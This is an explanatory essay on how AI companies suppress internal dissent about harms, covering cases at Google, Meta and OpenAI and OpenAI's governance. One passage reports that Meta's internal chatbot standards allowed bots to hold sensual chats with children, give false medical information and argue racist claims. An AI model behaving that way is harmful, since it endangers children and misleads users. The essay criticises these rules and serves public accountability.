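# Suppressed dissent and institutional capture in AI companies: cases and remedies

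## How criticism gets silenced inside a company

Most knowledge of an AI product's harms starts with someone who works for the company that makes it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI test their own systems and largely decide for themselves which results to publish. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article by the legal scholar Sonia Katyal from around 2018, describes an information asymmetry between the industries that design AI and the public. Outsiders who want to narrow that gap depend heavily on employees, who are paid by the company that disclosure would hurt.

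Since 2020, researchers and engineers at several AI companies have said publicly that managers held back research, dismissed warnings or punished the people who raised them. The companies have disputed some of these accounts and conceded others. Social scientists have studied for more than fifty years why organisations fail to hear their own members, and the vocabulary from that research applies fairly well to these cases.

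### Capture, drift and suppressed dissent

Institutional capture happens when those meant to check an organisation, inside or outside it, come to serve the interests they should check. The better-known kind happens to regulators. An agency relies on the industry it polices for information, its officials hope to work in that industry later, and over time the agency takes the industry's side. Inside a company, the checkers may be a safety team, an ethics reviewer or the board of directors. The company doesn't need to lobby or bribe them, because it already sets their budget and controls most of what they see.

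NASA, the US space agency, offers a well-documented example. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, a presidential commission told the agency to create a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over all safety staff. NASA created the office. But the safety staff at each space centre went on drawing their money from the activities they oversaw, as the sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *System Effects*, recounts. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia. The official inquiry, by the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, concluded that safety personnel who did not speak up could not provide the "checks and balances" that were their job. (Vaughan worked on the board's staff, so the two accounts are not fully independent.)

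Mission drift is the gradual movement of an organisation's decisions away from its stated purpose. A company that openly proposes a new policy, gives its reasons and faces the criticism isn't drifting, even if the new policy is a bad one. When a company drifts, there is no clear point at which to object, because each decision differs only slightly from the one before. A company may also drift first and make the change official later, for example by openly rewriting a policy that its managers stopped following a year earlier.

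Suppressed dissent is criticism that managers punish, block or ignore by design, or that people never voice because they expect punishment. Dissent may well be suppressed when an engineer sends it to a reporting address that nobody has a duty to answer, but not when the people in charge hear her case and reject it with a reasoned answer. Unvoiced criticism is the hardest form to detect. It often results from a chilling effect, in which people who were not themselves punished stay silent because they saw what happened to others.

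A chilling effect can arise even when nobody meant to punish anyone. *Sounds of Silence*, a short account by the management scholars Morrison and Milliken of their research on organisations, describes an employee who voices dissent and soon afterwards misses an expected promotion. Colleagues connect the two events and spread the story. Soon people throughout the organisation believe that managers punish critics, whether or not the dissent affected the promotion.

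### How harm stays hidden without a conspiracy

Suppose a tester at an AI company finds, nine days before a new chatbot launches, that it gives dangerous medical advice in a small share of very long conversations.

Like many people in the industry, the tester is paid partly in company shares, which will probably be worth more if the launch goes well. So are her manager and the colleague she asks for a second opinion. The money can influence them even if they never think about it, because they would all prefer the problem to be minor, and the evidence is limited enough for them to conclude that it is.

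A competitor, meanwhile, plans to release a similar product the same month. Everyone can state the effect of a delay in days and dollars, but the harm from the flaw is a guess. Vaughan found the same imbalance at NASA and called it a culture of production. The agency halted flights for unmistakable dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but its schedule and budget didn't allow thorough analysis of ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Something similar may be happening in AI. AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in the industry, lists among its anonymous cases a claim that OpenAI cut safety evaluations of its flagship models from months to days. AIWI worked from public reports and did not contact the companies, so the claim remains an allegation.

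A tester reports a problem to her manager, who tells a director that the team has seen "some issues in edge cases". Each retelling is defensible and a little milder than the last. Studies going back to the 1960s have found that subordinates play down bad news when they report upward. In *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) gave that name to the collective result, a widespread withholding of information about potential problems. They trace it partly to senior managers, who fear negative feedback, especially from subordinates. Many also assume that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that agreement is a sign of health. Staff notice this and come to share the belief that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. Executives then hear no objections and assume that everyone agrees.

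A company lawyer joins the discussion. Because courts can order a firm to hand over its internal documents, she advises the team to keep speculation out of e-mail and to send the analysis through the legal department, where the confidentiality of legal advice may protect it. This advice is common and often sound, but the next team to run into the problem may find no record of it.

The chatbot ships, and no disaster follows, or none that anyone traces back to it. The next version shows the same flaw slightly more often, and the team now has a precedent for shipping it. Vaughan calls this step the normalisation of deviance, a term she developed in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She studied the O-rings, rubber seals that kept hot gas from escaping between segments of the shuttle's booster rockets. The design allowed no erosion of the seals. When erosion appeared on the second shuttle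 flight, engineers examined it, calculated a safety margin and accepted it, and that acceptance became the baseline for later decisions.

The warnings that followed were easy to misread. Some were mixed: a flight with damage might come before a flight without any, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. Others were weak, because they arose in circumstances so unusual that a repeat seemed unlikely. Some eventually became so routine that engineers thought they showed the machine was behaving as predicted.

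The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, advised against flying below 53°F. Their own managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and the shuttle lifted off at 36°F. All seven crew members died. Vaughan, in a chapter of a NASA history volume (2006), points out that engineers normally had to show that a flight was safe, but that night managers wanted proof that it was unsafe. The engineers didn't have that proof, and after pressing their concern for a while they fell silent.

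People across NASA knew about the O-ring problem, and the agency held a formal, adversarial four-level review, open to all, before every launch. But the reviewers relied on the project teams for engineering analysis, so they received the teams' own conclusion that the erosion was acceptable. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, meaning that an organisation's structure obscures how serious a problem is from the people responsible for oversight, without anyone concealing it. An outside safety panel was independent, but it inspected rarely and heard only about problems that NASA's engineers had already classed as serious. This is discouraging for AI companies, because a review board can be vigorous and open and still approve a bad decision if it cannot test the claims it receives.

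Vaughan told Columbia Magazine, for *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, that the commission's report had led her to expect "amoral, calculating managers", but in the archives she found people following their agency's procedures. Her finding concerns one agency and doesn't clear the managers of any other organisation. Whether someone at an AI company deliberately buried a result has to be judged on the evidence in each case. The problem is probably worse for AI, because NASA recovered its boosters and could look at the seals after a flight, whereas a chatbot's mistakes fall on users who may never report them.

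### Whether to speak: a simple model

The tester in the example still has a choice, since she could go over her manager's head. A small model, offered purely as an illustration, helps to show what she is weighing. She speaks if

p × B > r × L

where p is the chance that speaking changes the decision, B is the value she puts on that change, r is the chance of retaliation (harm done to an employee because he or she raised a concern) and L is the loss that retaliation would bring. B includes other people's safety, to whatever extent she cares about it. Dividing both sides by p gives the bar that B has to clear, r × L ÷ p. With a loss of $1 million, which is not extravagant where much of the pay comes in shares, the bar moves like this:

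| Chance of retaliation (r) | Chance of changing the decision (p) | B must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.05 | $6 million |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | $2 million |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | $1.5 million |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | $0.5 million |

When criticism would cost an employee $6 million, she will speak only if she believes she is preventing a grave harm. She will keep quiet about smaller worries, such as the first bit of erosion on a seal, so the company loses early warnings when problems are usually easiest to fix.

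The remedies act on different terms. Legal protection lowers r, because an employer who retaliates risks a lawsuit, and it lowers L if a court can award compensation. Anonymous reporting also lowers r if the anonymity holds. Dropping non-disparagement clauses, which forbid people to criticise the company even with true or public information, removes one source of L for those who leave. Independent review, by people who do not depend on the company and can publish their findings, raises p, and so does a rule that decision-makers must answer written objections. A public correction, in which a company states what it got wrong and what it has changed, can raise p for the next employee by showing her that criticism had an effect. The bar depends on the ratio of r to p, so doubling p lowers it as much as halving r, and it can stay high for someone who is protected from punishment but expects to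 be ignored.

Interviews partly support the model but also show where it falls short. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) reports interviews with 40 full-time employees recruited from part-time business classes at a large urban university. Thirty-four of them had at some point felt unable to raise an issue with their bosses that they thought important. As reasons, 25% mentioned futility, which is a low p, and 22.5% mentioned retaliation or punishment, which is r and L. But 30% feared a label such as "troublemaker", and 27.5% feared damage to relationships they relied on. The most and least common of these reasons differ by only three people, so the ranking means little. It matters more that the social reasons appear at all, because a statute that forbids dismissal can't easily stop colleagues from leaving someone out of conversations she needs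 to do her job.

Milliken and colleagues acknowledge that a calculation of expected harms and benefits leaves out emotion. A frightened person recalls other frightening cases more readily and may overestimate the danger, so r in the model is a belief that can be well above the real rate. The value of p also depends on what people expect their colleagues to do. Twenty-six of the 34 thought that colleagues knew about the same issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. If each of them assumes that someone else will eventually speak, each will see little point in speaking herself.

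The model also leaves out doubt. The tester may be wrong about the flaw, and a false alarm would waste her colleagues' time and damage her credibility. Moral duty is missing as well. It leads some people to speak even when they expect to lose more than they gain, though it doesn't always prevail. One interviewee at a financial firm said he had felt "a moral imperative to act" when managers were easing out a co-worker, but had done nothing. Finally, the model counts no harm from silence itself, whereas Morrison and Milliken describe the prolonged strain of knowing about a problem while behaving as if it did not exist.

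An employee who objects can also resign. In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman divided responses to a failing organisation into exit (leaving) and voice (staying and trying to change it). Loyalty makes people more likely to choose voice, but easy exit undermines it. Hirschman observed that voice was "fatally weakened" in cases where the most valuable members were the ones who left. This could happen at AI companies, since their best safety researchers can usually find work elsewhere, and each resignation over safety may leave behind a staff less inclined to object.

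Hirschman's distinction between private and public goods applies to researchers who quit AI companies. He wrote that emigrants to America soon stopped caring about the communities they had left, because leaving really did take them away from the problem. But a researcher who quits over a dangerous product still lives in the world where the company sells it. She has a reason to keep criticising from outside, so the contract she signs on leaving can matter as much as anything that happened while she worked there.

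### The selection problem

The famous cases can't be used to measure how much suppression there is, because many objections never become public. Managers quietly heed some and completely silence others. Suppose two companies each have 100 serious internal objections in a year. Managers at the first act on 90 and silence eight, while managers at the second act on ten and silence 88. At each company, the remaining two end up in the newspapers, so a reader of the news can't tell which company suppresses more dissent.

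AIWI's collection of whistleblowing cases is careful work, but it is skewed toward complaints that became public. The organisation identified more than 70 cases at leading AI and technology companies and, as of March 2026, had published 22 of them, six with named people and 16 anonymous. It reports that every named case had an impact on the company. But it counts increased public or regulatory scrutiny as impact, and a case without any scrutiny is unlikely to have come to its attention. Most of the named whistleblowers had first raised their concerns internally, and AIWI infers that people go outside after internal channels fail. That may be right about these people, but their cases can't be used to estimate how often internal channels work, since an employee whose manager fixed the problem had no reason to become a whistleblower.

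Counts by company are also hard to interpret. OpenAI accounts for six of the 16 anonymous cases and xAI for five, which could reflect more suppression, more press attention, or staff who feel freer to talk to reporters. The people who come forward are also unusual. Katyal described Christopher Wylie, who in 2018 exposed the harvesting of some 50 million Facebook profiles for political advertising, as one of the few technology whistleblowers to risk liability for breaking a nondisclosure agreement. No collection includes the people who read a similar contract and decided to keep quiet.

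A single case can establish that a mechanism operated at one company. To learn how often it operates, researchers have to ask people who did not speak up, and the available answers come from other industries. Morrison and Milliken cite a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought that their organisation encouraged employees to express opinions openly. A similar anonymous survey of AI staff would give a better estimate of the rate than any number of case histories, although people who soften bad news for their managers may also soften it in a survey run by their employer.

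## Google, Meta and OpenAI: research on harm that was held back

Companies usually check their researchers' papers before anyone outside sees them. A reviewer may look for mistakes, trade secrets or private data, and a lawyer may look for statements that could lose a lawsuit. Most of this is routine, and some of it improves the work. But it also lets managers block a finding without disputing it, by calling the paper late, incomplete or legally risky.

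Researchers at Google, Meta and OpenAI have accused their employers of holding back research on harm. The evidence is uneven. At Google, journalists obtained the draft paper and some of the e-mails. Six Meta researchers have given sworn declarations, and judges have read some of the company's internal messages. The complaint about OpenAI rests mostly on press reports of what a few people said.

### Google: a paper approved, then refused

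In 2020 Timnit Gebru helped to lead the Ethical AI group at Google, which was building large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots. She wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?* with Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, and other colleagues. The parrots are the models, which CNN Business explained put words together without truly understanding them. *Stochastic Parrots* warned about the environmental damage from building ever larger models, and about the prejudices that a model picks up from huge quantities of internet text. It also asked who benefits from these systems and who is harmed, according to VentureBeat, which obtained a draft.

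Google expected its researchers to put a paper through internal review before they submitted it to a conference. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that Gebru had shared the draft only a day before the deadline, although the review required two weeks. According to AI News (2021), he said the paper was approved for submission before the reviewers had responded. A group of dissenting employees also said that the internal process had first cleared the paper, according to Information Age.

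Megan Kacholia, a vice president at Google Research, afterwards asked Gebru to confirm that the authors would withdraw the paper or take Google's name off it. Dean criticised the paper's content as well as the timing. NDTV reported that, in his view, it left out findings on how to make models more efficient and recent work on reducing bias.

Any referee might make comments like these, and they may have been fair. But authors normally respond by adding the missing work, and removing Google's name from a paper doesn't correct anything in it. The request makes more sense if managers disliked seeing the company's name on the argument. A company may reasonably care about that, but that concern is separate from the paper's quality. Dean's complaint about timing could be checked against Google's records. If the company often approved other papers on a day's notice, lateness does very little to explain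 the request.

Gebru asked who had reviewed the paper and how, and wanted a more transparent process for later papers. She told Kacholia that without more discussion she would plan to resign after a transition period, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Google AI ethicist says she was fired after challenging company on diversity* (2020). She also wrote to an internal e-mail group for women and their allies, criticising Google's record on hiring women and describing what had happened to her work. Data Center Dynamics quoted a passage in which she complained that under the company's process "any privileged person can decide that they don't want your paper out".

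Gebru's employment at Google ended the next day. Dean told staff that she had offered to resign and that Google had accepted. Gebru replied that she had set conditions and had not resigned. Fortune (2020) reported her saying that managers ended her employment at once because her message to the e-mail group was "inconsistent with the duties of a manager".

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Gebru had offered to leave after a transition if Google refused her conditions, which fits "resignation". Google refused them and chose to end her access immediately, which fits "dismissal". It is less clear whether her e-mail to colleagues was the real reason for the haste or a pretext. It may have been reason enough, since she had told them that writing more documents inside Google was useless and that pressure should come from outside.

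Gebru announced her departure on Twitter, and by 4 December more than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other people had signed a letter of protest, MIT Technology Review (2020) reported. Bender gave that magazine a copy of the draft. Google's managers had no authority over her because she didn't work there, and the paper had already gone to the conference. If Google employees had written all of it, it might never have come out. The paper appeared in the conference proceedings in 2021, according to Language Log's *Stochastic parrots*, with an author named "Shmargaret Shmitchell", a thin disguise for Margaret Mitchell, another leader of the Ethical AI group, who had also lost her job by then.

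AIWI, the whistleblower support group, credits the case with structural changes to Google's AI ethics work and says it contributed to the creation of a responsible AI unit. AIWI lists no new rule on who may stop a paper or what reasons they must give, so the changes might not have addressed the point Gebru had raised.

### Meta: lawyers in the research process

Google's managers tried to stop a finished paper. Meta's researchers describe control that began much earlier, with the choice of what to study.

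In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee of Facebook (as Meta was then called), disclosed internal documents on how the company's products affected teenagers. Several researchers say that Meta responded by tightening its control over research. On 8 September 2025 six current and former employees went public with a disclosure to Congress and two federal regulators. Whistleblower Aid (2025), which represented them, said that Meta had deleted or doctored research on children exposed to grooming and sexual harassment. Much of that research concerned virtual reality (VR), in which a user wears a headset and moves a virtual body through a shared space.

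Two of the six testified to a Senate subcommittee the next day. One of them, Cayce Savage, had led research on young people's safety in VR. In her written testimony, *Statement of Cayce Savage*, Savage (2025) recalled that Meta gave her a legal counterpart who decided what she could study and checked that her reports would not create "risk" if they became public. Managers told her not to investigate what kinds of harm children were experiencing. Teenagers and parents had regularly told her about bullying and sexual solicitation, but she couldn't tell the senators what percentage of children experienced them because Meta hadn't let her find out.

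Jason Sattizahn, who worked at Meta from 2018 to 2024, described the procedure in more detail in *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025). He said researchers on sensitive subjects had to show a lawyer their plans, data and reports at every stage. Lawyers could rule out a topic, a method or a particular question before a study began, and could halt the study while it was running. Afterwards they softened or removed findings, had recordings and notes destroyed, and restricted which colleagues could read the result. He also said Meta had outside contractors hold reports of harm so that the company could claim not to know about them.

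In one of Sattizahn's surveys, 44% of VR users reported some harm during the previous three weeks. That figure includes rudeness, which 39% reported, but 14% reported physical sexual advances. Harm in VR had caused anxiety or stress for 47% of women and 23% of men. In *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, his written answers to the senators, Sattizahn (2025) said that after these results a company lawyer told him to remove all questions about emotional and psychological harm from later surveys. He recalled that when he objected, she replied, "I know, this is ridiculous, but we have to do it."

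If his account is right, later surveys would have produced no evidence of emotional harm because they no longer included questions about it, so nobody at Meta needed to falsify the results.

Documents the whistleblowers gave Congress suggest that the practice went beyond one lawyer. In a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, ten senators described a "Social Issues Protocol" that required additional review of research on subjects such as suicide, eating disorders, bullying and child trafficking (Office of Senator Blackburn, 2025). Researchers could not ask teenagers questions that might lead them to talk about dieting or body image. When staff asked why Meta had refused a study, lawyers reportedly cited "regulatory concerns" and the risk to the company's reputation.

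Some of this has an innocent explanation, because a careless question about dieting can distress a 14-year-old with an eating disorder. A university ethics board might also refuse such a question, but it would cite the child's welfare, whereas the reasons the senators quoted concern Meta's interests.

The law also gives companies a reason to avoid learning that children use their products. The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act restricts how companies may collect data from children under 13. Savage argued that if Meta acknowledged how many of these children used its headsets, it would have to remove them and report fewer users to shareholders. The senators' letter also mentions an effort to avoid "actual knowledge" of children on the platform. Meta later lowered the minimum age for its headsets from 13 to 10. Sattizahn said that internal documents presented the change partly as an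 alternative to finding and removing underage users, and partly as a source of growth.

### Meta's reply

Meta rejected the allegations. A spokesperson, Dani Lever, said the whistleblowers had stitched their examples together to fit "a predetermined and false narrative". The company denied that lawyers could approve or reject research projects and said lawyers never edited results. It also said that it had no blanket ban on research about children under 13 and that it had approved almost 180 studies on safety and well-being in VR since 2022.

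The number of studies is a weak answer to this complaint, because Meta could have done many studies whether or not lawyers removed material from them. Sattizahn agreed that Meta did such research, and he and the other whistleblowers had carried out many of the studies themselves. They objected to what lawyers had removed.

Meta has a better, though incomplete, argument about deleted data. In Germany, where Meta resumed headset sales in 2022, a teenage boy told Sattizahn in an interview that strangers in VR had sexually propositioned him and his sibling, who was under ten. Sattizahn said that his supervisor ordered the recording deleted and that the final report omitted the allegation, according to Washington Post reporting cited by PBS News (2025). Lever answered that global privacy rules require companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without verifiable parental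 consent.

Sattizahn replied that the rules did not apply, because he had not questioned or identifiably recorded the younger child. This reading seems too narrow, since European data protection law covers people of any age and a recorded voice can identify the speaker. But he also said that the boy's mother was present and had consented. Privacy is a reason to protect a recording or remove names from a report, but it hardly explains the removal of an anonymous account of what happened. Meta's designers would have needed that account to prevent similar incidents.

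Restrictions on research also weaken the evidence against the company. Since Savage could not measure how often children were harmed, the evidence consists of testimony, app store reviews and rough estimates, such as one employee's guess that more than 80% of the users in a virtual room were underage. Meta can fairly call such evidence selective, but its objection would be stronger if it had allowed the survey.

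The allegation of retaliation is harder to assess. Senator Chuck Grassley, who sponsors a bill to protect AI whistleblowers, said at the hearing that Sattizahn's review in March 2023 had rated him above expectations. That October, Sattizahn told his leadership that Meta was violating the children's privacy law, and Meta dismissed him six months later. This sequence appears in the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Hidden Harms* (2026). The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove a motive by itself, and a hearing collects testimony without deciding who is right. Some of the pressure he described is also ambiguous. Lawyers warned him that he might have to answer in public for the findings if he ignored their advice, which a researcher could take as a threat even if the lawyers meant only to explain how lawsuits work.

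### What courts have established about Meta

The strongest evidence on the role of lawyers comes from four internal documents that Meta handed over in a lawsuit the District of Columbia filed in 2023 over harm to teenagers. Meta later tried to take them back as confidential legal communications. The documents date from November 2022 to July 2023 and concern teenagers on Meta's platforms generally, so they don't directly confirm what happened in VR.

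Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia read internal Meta messages privately and described them in an October 2025 order in *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* In two of the documents, researchers relayed lawyers' advice to remove parts of a study that showed Meta knew about teenagers' developmental vulnerability, because government investigators could use it. Another was about efforts to block or redesign mental health research because of lawsuits. Meta did not dispute that the messages were genuine.

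The crime-fraud exception in American law removes the confidentiality of legal advice when a client seeks it to commit a crime, a fraud or certain other kinds of misconduct. Williams applied the exception only on the standard of probable cause, and stated in a footnote that she was not deciding whether Meta had done anything wrong. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

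Two California courts then examined the same four documents and reached the opposite conclusion in January 2026. *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which supported Meta's request that an appeals court overturn the District's order, quotes the rulings at some length. A federal judge considered sworn statements from the employees, which Williams had declined to do, and found no sign that Meta had destroyed the underlying research. A state judge in Los Angeles held that lawyers may confidentially advise a company on the direction of its future research, how to characterise it and whether to publish it, as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation.

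These rulings are a success for Meta, and anyone who cites the District's order should mention them. But they settle less about suppression than they might appear to, because a company can hold back research on harm without breaking any rule of evidence. The federal judge found no irreversible alteration because "the pre- and post-advice versions exist". That implies that the versions differ, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that lawyers had no influence on results, even if researchers typed the changes themselves. Much of what Savage and Sattizahn complained about is described in the Los Angeles ruling as legitimate legal work.

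New Mexico sued Meta over the sexual exploitation of children and harm to their mental health. The state's lawyers argued that the company's public assurances contradicted internal findings that it kept secret, MLex reported. On 24 March 2026, after a trial of nearly seven weeks, a jury agreed that Meta had made false or misleading statements and had hidden what it knew, as PBS News reported in *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children* (2026). The jurors found thousands of violations, and the penalty came to $375 million. Meta said it would appeal, according to Fortune (2026). A judge heard the second phase. The New Mexico Department of Justice (2026), which brought the case, puts the total at $942 million, with five years of supervised reform.

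By late 2026, a jury had found that Meta concealed knowledge of harm from the public, but neither the jury nor the three judges had ruled on whether lawyers suppressed the VR studies. The verdict may also lead lawyers to conclude that companies should not do such research, since a company can be liable for hiding harm only if it knew about it. The whistleblowers say that Meta drew this lesson from Haugen's disclosure.

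### Meta's rules for chatbots

Legal review at Meta could also be permissive. *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (Reuters, August 2025) described an internal document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable behaviour when they built and trained Meta's chatbots. The standards allowed bots to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation, produce false medical information, and help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

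Reuters reported in Global News that, according to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. It removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them, and called their inclusion an error. *An internal Meta AI document said chatbots could have 'sensual' conversations* reports that Meta told Engadget its policies prohibit content that sexualises children and that the document's many examples and notes were separate from those policies.

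That distinction matters less because staff and contractors used the document to decide what was acceptable, so in practice an example could work as a rule. The defence that the passage was an error is more plausible, given the document's length, but several departments still signed off on it, either without noticing it or after noticing it and letting it through. An ethicist who approves such a rule, for whatever reason, is no longer acting as a check. An outsider could not tell from the approval alone whether it resulted from institutional capture or a hurried reading of 200 pages.

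Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, told Reuters that allowing a user to post troubling material is different from producing it oneself. Meta's researchers had spent years studying harm that users did to each other. A chatbot's words would come from the company's own product, which is a reason for more research into harm before release. The senators noted that by December 2023 Meta had surveyed parents about generative AI, and that the parents wanted more controls.

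According to LexisNexis' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors*, New Mexico alleges, citing internal messages filed in its lawsuit, that Zuckerberg approved minors' access to AI companions after safety staff warned that these could engage in sexual interactions, and that Meta rejected the staff's recommendations. Even if this is true, it may not be a case of suppressed dissent, because the staff seem to have delivered their warning to the person in charge, who decided against them. That depends partly on whether he gave them a reasoned answer and whether the people who objected faced any consequences.

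### OpenAI: economic research and "advocacy"

The dispute at OpenAI concerned research on jobs. Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, left the company in September 2025 and later joined METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In a farewell message, he wrote that his team faced a tension between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. Sources described the message to WIRED, according to eWeek's article *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. At least one other member of the team had left in recent months.

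Four people familiar with the matter told WIRED that OpenAI had become more guarded about releasing studies that emphasised the economic downsides of AI. No published account describes a formal review process like Meta's protocol or names a paper that managers stopped. The pressure seems to have come from what the company wanted to hear, which is difficult to prove or disprove.

After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote in a memo that the company should build solutions as well as identify problems, according to Particle's *OpenAI Faces Scrutiny Over Economic Research as Departures Highlight Publishing Limits*. OpenAI said its economists still published rigorous work. It added that it had hired a chief economist and widened its research to include the benefits and social effects of AI, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic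 Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*.

Kwon's position is reasonable as a statement of what a company should do, but as a condition for publishing research it would favor positive findings about AI. An economist who found that AI saves people time could publish at once, because there would be no problem to solve. One who found that AI is eliminating entry-level jobs might have no solution to offer, and OpenAI might not have one either. Nobody has shown that OpenAI applied such a condition, but staff who read the memo could have inferred one and decided not to propose research on harms.

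Some retellings have made the claims stronger. According to Gizmodo, Cunningham wrote that the team was "pretty much" functioning as an advocacy arm, which is a stronger claim than a tension between two roles. AIWI states as fact that OpenAI suppressed research on negative economic effects, but on the public evidence this is an allegation from a few insiders, two of whom resigned over it. A year earlier, OpenAI had also broken up its AGI Readiness team and moved its economic researchers, as Fortune (2024) reported. After an ordinary reorganisation like this, researchers may find a new chain of command less sympathetic without anyone intending to silence them.

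### Telling review from suppression

The companies' best defence is that both quality control and legal advice are legitimate. The Chamber of Commerce defends legal advice well. An employee may write "this is negligence" in a note when she means only that something worries her, and in court an opponent can present her guess as the company's conclusion. Lawyers who catch such language make documents more accurate. Managers who fear that anything they tell a lawyer will be used as evidence may also stop asking for advice, including on how to obey the law.

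This defence covers changes to wording, but much less of what the Meta researchers described. If a lawyer asks a researcher to replace "users are suffering" with "12 of 40 respondents said", the finding becomes more precise, but if she asks for the question to be removed from the survey, there is no finding. Confidentiality protects what a lawyer and client say to each other, but it doesn't normally make the facts in a study secret just because a lawyer read it.

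Companies tend to blur another difference between quality review and legal review. A good scientific referee should hold reassuring and alarming results to the same standard, but a lawyer looking for liability can't, because only alarming results create it. Legal review of research therefore favours reassuring findings, even if every lawyer is honest and careful. A company can limit this bias by having lawyers advise and giving the decision to someone else, who has to weigh the legal risk against the value of knowing the results.

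Suppose a company's researchers finish 100 studies, half reassuring and half alarming. Reviewers clear 45 of the reassuring studies and 20 of the alarming ones. Outsiders then see 65 studies, 69% of them reassuring. All 65 may be accurate, and the company can truthfully say it released 65 studies on safety. To detect the bias, someone has to see the rejected studies too and compare how often reviewers rejected each kind.

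That comparison would still miss studies that never began unless it included proposals and questionnaires as well as finished reports. Registered reports are one way round the problem. Reviewers approve a study's question and method before anyone knows the result, and commit to publishing whatever it shows. Meta used this format in 2024 when it offered Instagram data to outside researchers through the nonprofit Center for Open Science. The Center selected the proposals, but Meta kept the right to assess each request for data, which Sattizahn regarded as a veto. Meta also withheld the content that users had seen. Registered reports remove the temptation to withhold a bad result, but they are of little use if the company can refuse the data that would produce it.

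Written criteria help if they are specific enough to bind the reviewers. Google had a rule about the number of days for review, but the dispute over Gebru's paper was about who could overturn an approval and on what grounds. Meta's protocol listed sensitive topics, so researchers could tell which proposals would get extra scrutiny but not what would make one fail. A usable rule would specify the permitted grounds for refusal, such as a factual error, an identifiable participant or a trade secret, and would exclude embarrassment to the company.

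Researchers should also know who is reviewing their work and get reasons they can answer. Gebru asked for this at Google. Savage knew which lawyer was reviewing her work, but this seems to have helped her little, since nobody outside the company can examine a lawyer's confidential advice. A manager who stops a study could record the decision and the reason in a separate document, leaving the legal advice private. Keeping the version from before the review would also help. The California rulings favored Meta partly because earlier versions had survived, so this rule also benefits a company that has nothing to hide.

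In September 2025 the ten senators asked Meta for most of the information an outsider would need to judge whether its reviewers were even-handed. They requested every proposal about minors under the Social Issues Protocol, the reasons for each refusal or required change, and the names of the people who decided. An outsider would also need the proposals that Meta expected to produce favorable results.

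## OpenAI: from nonprofit control to a public benefit corporation

Company lawyers and ethics reviewers answer to executives and so find it hard to overrule them. OpenAI's founders built a stronger check by putting the company under a charity whose directors had no duty to investors and could dismiss the chief executive. The directors dismissed him in November 2023, but five days later he was on his way back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. This episode is the clearest test so far of whether a legal structure can hold an AI company to its purpose.

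### The charity and the cap

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory incorporated in Delaware. Its founders, who included Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wanted to develop AI to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Donors paid for the work and nobody owned shares. In Delaware the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", as the Delaware Department of Justice noted in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

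Large models soon required more money than donors would give. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm that could sell stakes to investors and grant them to staff, but it capped what both groups could earn. The first investors could get back at most 100 times their money, and OpenAI expected lower multiples for later ones. Any return above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. For example, if one of the first investors put in $10 million and the stake would otherwise have returned $3 billion, the investor would get $1 billion and the nonprofit $2 billion.

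A cap that high did not limit ordinary venture capital returns. It was meant for the future OpenAI's founders envisioned, in which one company builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, and collects a large share of the world's income. Press reports in 2023 described a less publicized change, under which the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, doubling about every four years.

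The nonprofit's board kept control of the new arm. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes in it, and only directors without stakes could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI warned investors that it would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft had nevertheless committed about $13 billion by 2023, according to press accounts, without getting a board seat.

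### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the board's six members voted to remove Altman as chief executive. They were Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned the same day. In a public statement, the board said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work, but it gave no example.

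Microsoft learned of the dismissal minutes before the public did. The next day OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that the decision was not a response to malfeasance or to anything about the company's finances, business, safety or security. Employees knew that the board had dismissed a very successful chief executive for being less than candid, but not what he had been less than candid about.

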